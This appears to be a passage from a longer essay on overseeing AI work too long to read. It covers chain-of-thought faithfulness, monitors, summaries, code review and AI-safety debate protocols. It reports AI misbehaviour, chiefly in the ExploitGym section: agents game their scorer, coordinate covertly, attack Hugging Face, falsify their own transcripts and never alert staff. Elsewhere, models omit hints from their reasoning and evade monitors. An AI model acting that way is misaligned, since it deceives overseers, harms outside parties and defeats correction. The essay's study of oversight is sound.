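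Faithfulness is harder to test, because nobody has a complete account of the computation to compare with the text. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, avoided this problem by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

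Those models date from early 2025. Anthropic's more recent audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though Davies and Bearman report that its scores are improving in more powerful models. The hint test also detects only one kind of failure. A model may need the extra computation from writing more tokens even though what the words say doesn't matter, or it may hide information in its choice of words. To test for hidden information, researchers can paraphrase the text and see whether the model does worse. If it does, the model was relying on the exact wording in a way that a reader would miss.

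### Which steps changed the answer

If only a few steps matter, a reader might save time by finding those and skipping the rest. Du and colleagues measured how much each step matters by having the model continue from many points in its own working, 50 times from each. They defined a step's "advantage" as

chance of reaching the same final answer after the step − chance before it.

In one geometry problem, two steps looked equally important. The earlier step suggested there might be a mistake in the problem's setup, and the later one suggested that point A might be in the wrong place. Only the later step changed the chance of reaching the final answer. It exposed a sign error and raised that chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

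Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the measurements allowed. Special training helped a lot with chains of thought that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with those that ended in a right one. The study tested only models as judges, and people might do better, but a reader could not tell from the wording of those two steps which one to examine. Measuring the importance of the steps instead takes a lot of computing, with about 15,000 continuations needed for a chain of 300 steps.

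Du and colleagues found that, with the reasoning mode on, the smallest model was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards in 61 per cent of its responses, compared with 24 per cent with the mode off. They go too far in concluding that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write. Each of the 50 continuations contained written working, so a high score at the start shows that the model would probably succeed if it kept writing, but not whether it could have succeeded without writing.

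### Why the text is useful, and what happened with Astra

An unfaithful chain of thought can still be worth reading. Korbak and colleagues point out that models that misbehave often write down what they are doing, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". A second program, called a monitor, can look for such passages and block the action or pass it to a person. The monitor will miss some misbehaviour, but it may catch things that the model's actions alone would not reveal.

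They also warn that this advantage may not last. More training that rewards only correct answers could make chains of thought drift from readable English. If developers instead reward chains of thought for looking safe, models may learn to leave out incriminating parts while behaving just as badly. Even training only on final answers can affect the reasoning text, because the same weights produce both. New designs might let models reason at length without writing anything.

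In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that readers of its chain of thought are less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding the decline "across most output token lengths".

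OpenAI added that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The results therefore show that Astra can hide some things from a reader, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does so unprompted. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind likewise called its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, but said its reasoning was still legible.

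Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that sends numbers through the same layers several times before writing a token. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. Three passes through 80 layers would allow 240 steps, so the 200-step calculation would no longer need written working. Astra can do far more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could, though the design may not be the only reason. Several experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

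A shorter chain of thought is therefore not always easier to survey. Dropping repetition saves the reader time and loses nothing, but if steps have moved from the text into the activations, the reader would need something like feature tracing to recover them.

### Judging answers in a few minutes

People often have to judge an answer quickly, without reading much of the working. Two 2024 experiments tested how training affects readers in this position.

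Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models with a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs, and people had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passage questions and 18.3 for the programs. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take about 16 minutes to read at Brysbaert's speed, so someone reading at that speed could not have finished a typical passage in the time allowed.

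This could have happened without the models intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a model produces one wrong answer with an obvious gap and another with a confident but false detail. A hurried reader rejects the first and accepts the second, and the training then makes confident false details more common.

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to train models to solve school mathematics problems in ways that are easy to check. They first found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

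As a remedy, the researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. They also rewarded the prover, in a separate role, for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and then retrained the verifier on these. Over several rounds, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although they had taken no part in the training. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone. People also became worse at spotting errors in the deliberately misleading solutions, so the same procedure can produce arguments that are better at deceiving hurried readers.

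Both experiments used models that are now old, and answers that a person could read in full with a little more time. Since then, researchers have largely replaced the human readers with other models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, for example, gives a weaker model part of a chain of thought and tests whether it can continue the reasoning successfully. Researchers can easily repeat this test thousands of times, but a text that helps a weaker model may still be too hard for a person to follow in ten minutes.

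### What summaries leave out

Instead of spending 41 weeks reading the text, people can have a model read it and report on it. Claude's work on the zeta function is an example of this, because it involved summaries at every stage.

One copy of Claude, the coordinator, gave the subagents their tasks. When a subagent finished, the coordinator read its final message but rarely its files. It later mistakenly credited one subagent with repairing a gap in the proof when another had proposed the repair, and credited a referee with part of an argument that the subagent under review had written. Neither mistake affected the mathematics. The mistakes were discovered because *How the two-thirds argument was found* follows the complete logs. Someone with only the coordinator's summaries would have had no reason to suspect them.

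An accurate summary can also mislead. Two subagents refereed the central lemma of the final argument, and both accepted it. One thought the lemma was at least 99 per cent likely to be correct, but gave the whole result only about a 40 per cent chance of holding, because it relied heavily on earlier work that still needed scrutiny. A summary saying only that both referees accepted the lemma would be true, but it would omit the 40 per cent estimate, which a cautious reader would need most.

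The published account is a summary that Claude wrote from the logs, and no person edited it. Anthropic warns that nobody has independently verified the mathematics in it, although people did check the separate paper. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is closer to the original record. It takes 68 pages to cover three and a half hours of one subagent's work, even with short summaries in place of 47 of its 53 tool calls. Transcripts of this length for all 58 subagents that ran would fill nearly 4,000 pages.

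Those 68 pages contain none of the subagent's private chain of thought, because the system did not save it in readable form. The record shows almost no output for about 37 minutes, after which the subagent wrote out the whole argument in one go. Readers can follow the argument and the notes around it, but they can't see which alternatives the subagent considered in those 37 minutes. The most detailed record available is therefore missing the working that might explain the discovery.

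Someone who relies on a model's summary has to trust that the model noticed what mattered, and Du and colleagues found that models often miss it. They also have to trust the original text, since an accurate summary of an unfaithful chain of thought is just as unfaithful. Using one model to catch another's misbehaviour adds the risk that the two share a weakness or that one persuades the other. Davies and Bearman note that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when nobody intends it to.

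People can test a model that monitors reasoning without reading everything it reads. They can plant known misbehaviour in some runs and count how many of those runs the monitor misses, or compare monitors that see the chain of thought with monitors that see only the actions. Durán and Formanek accept this kind of evidence for simulations. For monitors and simulations alike, a good record on test cases is less reassuring when the real cases are different.

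Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that someone who relies on a dependable source without understanding the reasons does not have knowledge in the full sense. He worries that people will stop trying to understand things once models are usually right. He also describes these models as passing on information that people have already justified, which does not fit the zeta result, since no one had proved it before.

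Good references make a summary easier to check. In the 68-page transcript, each note that states a fact gives the number of the message where readers can confirm it. A reader who doubts a sentence can look up that message in minutes. This is a good way to find false statements, but not omissions, because a summary doesn't cite the messages it leaves out.

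## Agents that produce more work than people can review

The zeta function work involved about 60 subagents, on a problem a person had given them. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI worked together for days, though no one had asked them to. They were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to reconstruct what the agents had done from a record far too long to read. Software companies have a similar problem before releasing a program, because agents can write code faster than people can review it.

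### Nine days to identify the attackers

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports a total of over 70,000 messages and files. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

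Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They looked for ways to fool the test's scoring program, and METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

The dates below come from METR and from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and an improvised message board, but decide that the test need not stop |
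| 5 July | After an outage and a second alert, staff find that an internal service has been compromised |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate again |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
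| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents, and by then the attack had been over for a week. In another case, agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it only in August, at least 44 days later. Inspection time is only part of the delay in such cases, because people must first find out that there is something to inspect.

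The message board grew too fast for anyone to follow for long. In its first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or one every nine seconds. A person who needed ten seconds for each message would already have fallen behind, and more than a thousand other agents had yet to join.

But the early warnings were short, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of them or failed to act. Staff knew about a message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but OpenAI says its significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. The volume of the record does not explain this part of the failure, just as it does not explain why Knight Capital's 97 e-mails went unread.

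### A record that would take decades to read

METR's investigators worked mainly from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contains one agent's actions and chain of thought, and many run to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would contain about 975 million words. One person reading full-time at Brysbaert's average speed would need 34 years to read them. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

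The messages were shorter but hard to understand. About 63,000 of them were not files, so reading these at ten seconds each would take 175 hours. The first one on the main board was:

```
zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
```

An agent was asking for ideas about an impossible task. "No consumer" meant that no other part of the target program used the faulty part's output, so the fault didn't help an attacker. Most of the message is English words and names, but a person would need the agent's transcript to understand it. METR found that other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

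The investigators read many messages themselves, along with selected parts of many transcripts. AI agents picked most of these parts, OpenAI's researchers suggested some, and others were chosen at random. For the rest of the material, the investigators relied on random samples and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They also questioned nine of OpenAI's researchers.

On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts and wanted to know how much of the attack these covered. They picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the agent found who wrote only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. It then gave the investigators a much fuller set.

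When the investigators repeated the test on the fuller set of transcripts, the AI agent traced 99 of 100 messages to an author in the set and found the exact action that posted 93 of them. If the set had included an author for only 90 per cent of the messages, a random sample would give a result this good about three times in 10,000. The investigators could not have learned how many transcripts were missing by reading the original 285 more carefully.

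A sample of this size can give a good estimate of a share, but it will usually miss something rare. If ten of the 63,000 messages had described a separate attack, a random sample of 100 would have missed all ten about 98 per cent of the time.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all of the transcripts twelve times for particular kinds of behaviour. One sweep looked for agents attacking Hugging Face, another for agents tampering with their own transcripts, and another for agents trying to alert people. In each stretch of text, the model listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports for the investigators. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these sweeps, so it is based on a model's classifications, not a count by people.

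Even the reports came to well over a thousand pages, which would take at least 35 hours to read at 500 words a page. The investigators say they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from several sweeps, including the one on how the agents organised themselves into teams.

### Errors in the summaries and gaps in the record

METR's investigators tried to check the AI agents' work but often had to defer to it. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators found this only after follow-up work led them to add a sweep for tampering, which turned up at least 96 cases.

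Some summaries were misleading without being false. During the attack, one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised this did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to review the episode, it suggested that the summarising agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

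GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of reader, since about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of it. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have caught a lie. The investigators think a person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but no team of people could have done the same work in six days.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In over 7 per cent of them, agents had falsified the recorded results of some of their commands. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR cannot rule out better-hidden ones. Even an unaltered chain of thought may leave out what led to an action.

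Some of METR's conclusions are therefore much firmer than others. Its dating of the attack agrees with Hugging Face's independent findings. Its account of the agents' motives is weaker. A model reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak and labeled 97 as showing an interest in the scoring program, but the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The claim that no agent warned a person is also hard to confirm, because a single missed warning would make it false. The sweep found between three and six agents that considered warning someone and none that did.

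METR still does not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, still called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as those who study transport accidents in the United States. More access would have helped with the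 excluded questions, but it would also have given the investigators more to read.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since expanded its use of models that monitor other models' chains of thought. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the flagged activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

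In 30 minutes, a person can read about 7,100 words, or 9,500 tokens. That is less than 1 per cent of a million-token transcript, so staff will often have to decide without knowing what happened. As with a trading halt, they can stop the activity first and work out the cause later. The monitor still has to choose the right passage to show them.

OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if they had responded to it differently. The 30-minute rule addresses this by making stopping the default.

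### Twice as many changes, with fewer comments on each

Code review normally happens before any harm is done. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before someone merges it into the program. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can revert (undo) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer by using AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

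The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of this increase. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. This estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

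The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent. Applying the human shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

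| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. Since each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, each had roughly three and a half times as much code to read. At the same reading pace, someone who used to spend an hour a day on reviews would need three and a half.

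Studies of publicly available code also find little recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. Agents also wrote 72 per cent of the review comments. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Project maintainers may read a change without leaving a trace, as the first study points out, so people may have read more of these changes than the records show.

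Reviewers may be paying less attention to human-written code as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. In a typical quarter, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed was about 8 percentage points lower for those written with AI than for other pull requests. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds, until the two rates were nearly the same.

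### Two explanations for flat revert rates

As human review fell at the company, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, and He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. One explanation is that review still works, perhaps because reviewers save their effort for the changes that need it. Another is that reviewers approve code they haven't read, and the resulting faults don't lead to reverts.

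Some of the evidence supports the first explanation. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as written by AI were about as likely as the others to be reviewed by a human, but they received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging. If reviewers had approved AI's code without checking it carefully, one would expect fewer comments and faster merging.

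Reviewers may also get through more code because AI helps them read it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, found that 79 per cent used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25 per cent used it to decide which changes deserved attention. An approval without a comment may follow either a careful AI-assisted reading or a glance at a summary, and the company's records don't show which.

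The second explanation fits the reviewers' workload better. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month both before and after, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Almost all the extra reviews were therefore approvals that left no evidence of reading.

A flat revert rate doesn't rule this out, because someone has to notice a fault before they can revert the change behind it. Suppose automatic tests catch every fault that would immediately crash a program, and reviewers used to catch half of the subtler ones. If the reviewers stopped reading, twice as many subtle faults would get through, but the revert rate would hardly change until users ran into them. Developers may also fix a fault with a new pull request instead of reverting the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues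 could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems right. In April 2026, nearly a third of the pull requests had no human review, so if those changes were sound, human review was not the reason. For the pull requests that people did review, the company could test its reviewers with planted faults, much as researchers can test a monitor with planted misbehaviour. A reviewer who reads the code should catch more of the faults than one who only approves it, whatever happens to the revert rate.

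### Tests in place of reading

One engineer oversaw the translation of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust, in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines. Reading them at ten seconds each would take nearly 1,500 hours, or about 37 working weeks. An engineer who read day and night for all 11 days would have finished less than a fifth of them, without looking at any of the new code, so tests had to take the place of most of that reading.

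A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A test of a sorting function might give it the list 3, 1, 2 and require 1, 2, 3. Tests suit a port particularly well because the old program shows what the ported one should do. An engineer can run both on the same inputs and investigate only the cases where their results differ. If there is no old program to compare against, someone first has to decide what the right answers are.

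The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, gives some further assurance. It checks every line and rejects many memory errors, except in sections that programmers have marked as unsafe. But like a proof checker, it cannot check whether what it accepts is what people wanted. For example, a function that sorts a list in the wrong order can pass all of the compiler's checks.

Tests can find such a mistake only if someone tries an input that triggers it. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take over 580,000 years. Engineers therefore choose inputs that are likely to cause trouble, such as zero, an empty list or the largest number allowed, and hope that the program handles the rest the same way.

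That hope is less reasonable when the author writes the program to pass the tests. A function could pass the sorting test above by returning 1, 2, 3 every time. A human programmer would rarely do this, but the ExploitGym agents spent days looking for ways to pass their test without completing the task. Nothing suggests that the agents' code for Bun contains such tricks. Engineers can guard against them by keeping some tests where the agents can't see or change them, and by comparing the old and new programs on fresh inputs.

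Tests also don't give anyone an understanding of the code. If a user reports a fault next year, a new test can confirm that the output is wrong, but someone still has to find the cause among hundreds of thousands of lines. The engineers who wrote the old version could rely on their memory of it. With the new version, they will have to either read the code for the first time or ask an agent to find and fix the fault and decide whether to trust the fix.

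## Checking a long computation by examining a small part of it

Someone who checks a few random lines of a long argument will probably miss a single error. But a person who knows where the error is can lead a judge to it in minutes, even among a million steps. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed getting this help from two AI systems that argue against each other in front of a human judge.

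### Why random sampling misses a single error

Suppose one line of Alpöge's original 17,374,215-line proof were wrong and no proof checker had read it. Someone who read 10,000 lines at random would find the error with a probability of

10,000 ÷ 17,374,215 ≈ 0.06 per cent

after about 28 hours of work at ten seconds a line. For an even chance they would have to read half the proof, which would take 12 years.

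More generally, if k of N lines are wrong, a reader who picks n lines at random finds at least one error with a probability of about

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the lines were wrong, reading 500 of them would give a better than 99 per cent chance of finding an error. Sampling is therefore enough to check a conclusion that would still hold despite a few errors, such as an average of many measurements, but not to check a proof.

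### Narrowing a dispute by halves

Two people who disagree about a result can find the error much faster. Suppose Alice adds 4, 7, 2, 9, 5, 1, 8 and 6 and gets 43, while Bob gets 42. Instead of redoing the sum, a judge asks both for their running totals halfway through the part still in dispute:

| Round | Running total after | Alice | Bob | Numbers still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 numbers | 22 | 22 | Fifth to eighth |
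| 2 | 6 numbers | 29 | 28 | Fifth and sixth |
| 3 | 5 numbers | 28 | 27 | Fifth |

The judge now checks one step. Both had 22 before adding the fifth number, and 22 + 5 = 27, so Alice is wrong.

A computation of 1,048,576 steps works the same way. The first round leaves 524,288 steps in dispute, the second leaves 262,144, and after 20 rounds only one is left. At ten seconds for each round and for the final step, the judge needs three and a half minutes. Reading every step at that pace would take about a year and a half of full-time work. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so the 360 billion operations in the one-day weather forecast would take 39 rounds.

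The judge does not have to trust either party. If all of Alice's values are correct, Bob can only lead the judge to a correct step, and he loses. But the method needs definite intermediate values, and Irving and colleagues point out that it fails when the steps involve chance. If a simulation tosses a coin at each step, Alice can report heads every time. A million heads in a row is implausible, but the judge sees only one toss, and a single heads is plausible.

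The judge must also be able to settle the last step, and that step must bear on the question. For example, two parties could narrow a dispute about a language model's arithmetic to one multiplication of an activation by a weight. The judge would learn whether the program had run correctly, but not whether its answer was true.

Finally, one party has to be honest and able to find the error. Bob may have to do the whole computation, so the method saves time for the judge but not for Bob. If Alice and Bob make the same mistake, or agree to deceive the judge, there is no dispute to narrow.

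### Debate in ordinary language

Irving and colleagues want to use the same idea for questions that have no formal steps. In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that a fast passport service takes only two weeks. Instead of discussing beaches, prices and everything else, they follow one line of argument to a claim that the person can judge.

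Checking a computation through debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as a claim to test in each setting. In their simple test, two debating programs were given an image of a handwritten digit. One named the digit correctly and the other falsely, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge program that received no other information. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. These figures are not quite comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second.

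### Interactive proofs and the PCP theorem

Computer scientists have known since the 1990s that a weak checker can verify the work of a much more powerful party. In an interactive proof, the checker does this by asking questions that the other party cannot predict. Suppose someone claims to taste a difference between two colas that taste the same to a sceptic. The sceptic secretly tosses a coin to decide which cola to pour, then asks the person which it is. Someone who is guessing has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers can convince the sceptic that the person tastes a difference.

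*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarises the main result, IP = PSPACE. A checker with modest computing time can verify any computation that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, even one that takes exponentially long. The checker does this by questioning another party, which may need unlimited computing power.

The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") applies to any written solution that a checker can verify in a reasonable time by reading all of it. Someone can rewrite such a solution so that the checker has a real chance of noticing an error by reading only three bits at random places. Repeating the test makes an error less likely to go unnoticed.

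The rewriting works by spreading each error across the whole text. In a simplified example, the numbers 3 and 5 are the heights of a straight line at positions 1 and 2, and the rewritten text lists the line's height at every position from 1 to 1,000. Changing the 5 to a 6 produces a different line, which meets the first only at position 1, so 999 of the 1,000 heights change. Someone who compared the two lists at one random position would almost certainly notice the change. Real constructions use more complicated curves and must also include a test that the text describes a curve at all.

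These theorems apply to tasks with an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorems are false in general for computations that consult a source whose workings the checker cannot inspect, such as human opinion on whether a contract clause is fair.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that if a conclusion depends on thousands of judgements all being right, a checker may have to examine every one. They prove that a single AI system can still convince the checker if changing a small share of the judgements would not change the conclusion. If the conclusion tolerates errors in a share ε of the judgements, the checker needs to examine a number roughly proportional to 1/ε, however many there are in total. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer could give a computation this tolerance.

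This approach avoids debate's requirement for two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. But it can't help with an argument that one wrong judgement would ruin.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Debate can handle long arguments, at least in theory. The 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real AI system has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras instead proposed a "doubly-efficient" protocol, in which the honest debater and the judge both have limited time. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of her reasoning. The other, Bob, names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

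In a debate over the result of a computation, an honest debater can provably win with little more work than the computation itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the computation.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge has to read in this kind of debate. Suppose Alice lists the output of every gate in a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, each of which turns two bits into one. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob disputes, one for that gate's output and two for its inputs. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters.

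The 2023 protocol also allows for people giving different answers to the same question. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because its method is flawed. She estimates that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob challenges her, human raters look at that one study, and she wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

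Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore uses a number K to limit how much they may affect the final answer. If every estimate is off by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K points. The number of human judgements grows with K². With its published constants, the protocol needs about 20 million judgements for a single challenge even when K is 1. The proof was not designed to keep this number small, but a fixed number of judgements can still be far too many.

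The theorem also assumes that the AI systems can predict human judgements accurately, and that a person with enough time could check the whole written argument. It therefore doesn't cover a correct answer that an AI system can find but cannot justify in steps people can follow. It doesn't deal with human judgements that are consistently wrong either.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people and identified what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make an argument so large that both sides know it contains a mistake but neither can find it.

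Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which ones. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, and splits the claim in two:

1. It has no factor below some number X.
2. It has no factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the claims into smaller ones, nearly all of which will be true. If the honest debater has to guess which half to dispute in each of 20 rounds, they will find one false claim among 1,048,576 in about one debate in a million. Reading 10,000 of the claims at random would be much more likely to find it.

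The judge can't solve this by siding with whoever claims there is a hidden mistake, because a dishonest debater can claim the same about a correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which almost every step looks right, and two debaters who disagree about whether it contains an error.

Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge might see through the example with factors, since finding factors is known to be hard. But they constructed arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a train on a circular track. To build such an argument, they choose a smaller claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support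 the wrong answer.

Honest arguments about the same questions were also long. One pair of partial outlines had about 30 claims each, and less than half of the argument was filled in. The honest and dishonest debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points, so judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. They think many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind.

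### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate meant to remove the need to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that smaller claim. Human judgement settles the last round. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses points if she is wrong.

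Suppose Alice gives ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. The claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error among ten more claims in the next round, he will probably be off by only one point, so hiding it gains her very little.

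An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about the whole. For a stability number ρ, the condition is

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if 50 of the 200 are wrong, which is one in four, so ρ is 4. In a proof of 1,000 lines that all have to be right, one error in an unknown place gives each line a chance of 1 in 1,000 of being wrong and ruins the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000.

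The method thus suits evidence from many sources better than long proofs. An honest Alice with a correct but unstable argument may lose, because Bob can express slight doubts about many parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, since such an argument cannot be distinguished from a false one under the protocol. They suggest having AI systems prove mathematical claims in Lean and using debate for other claims.

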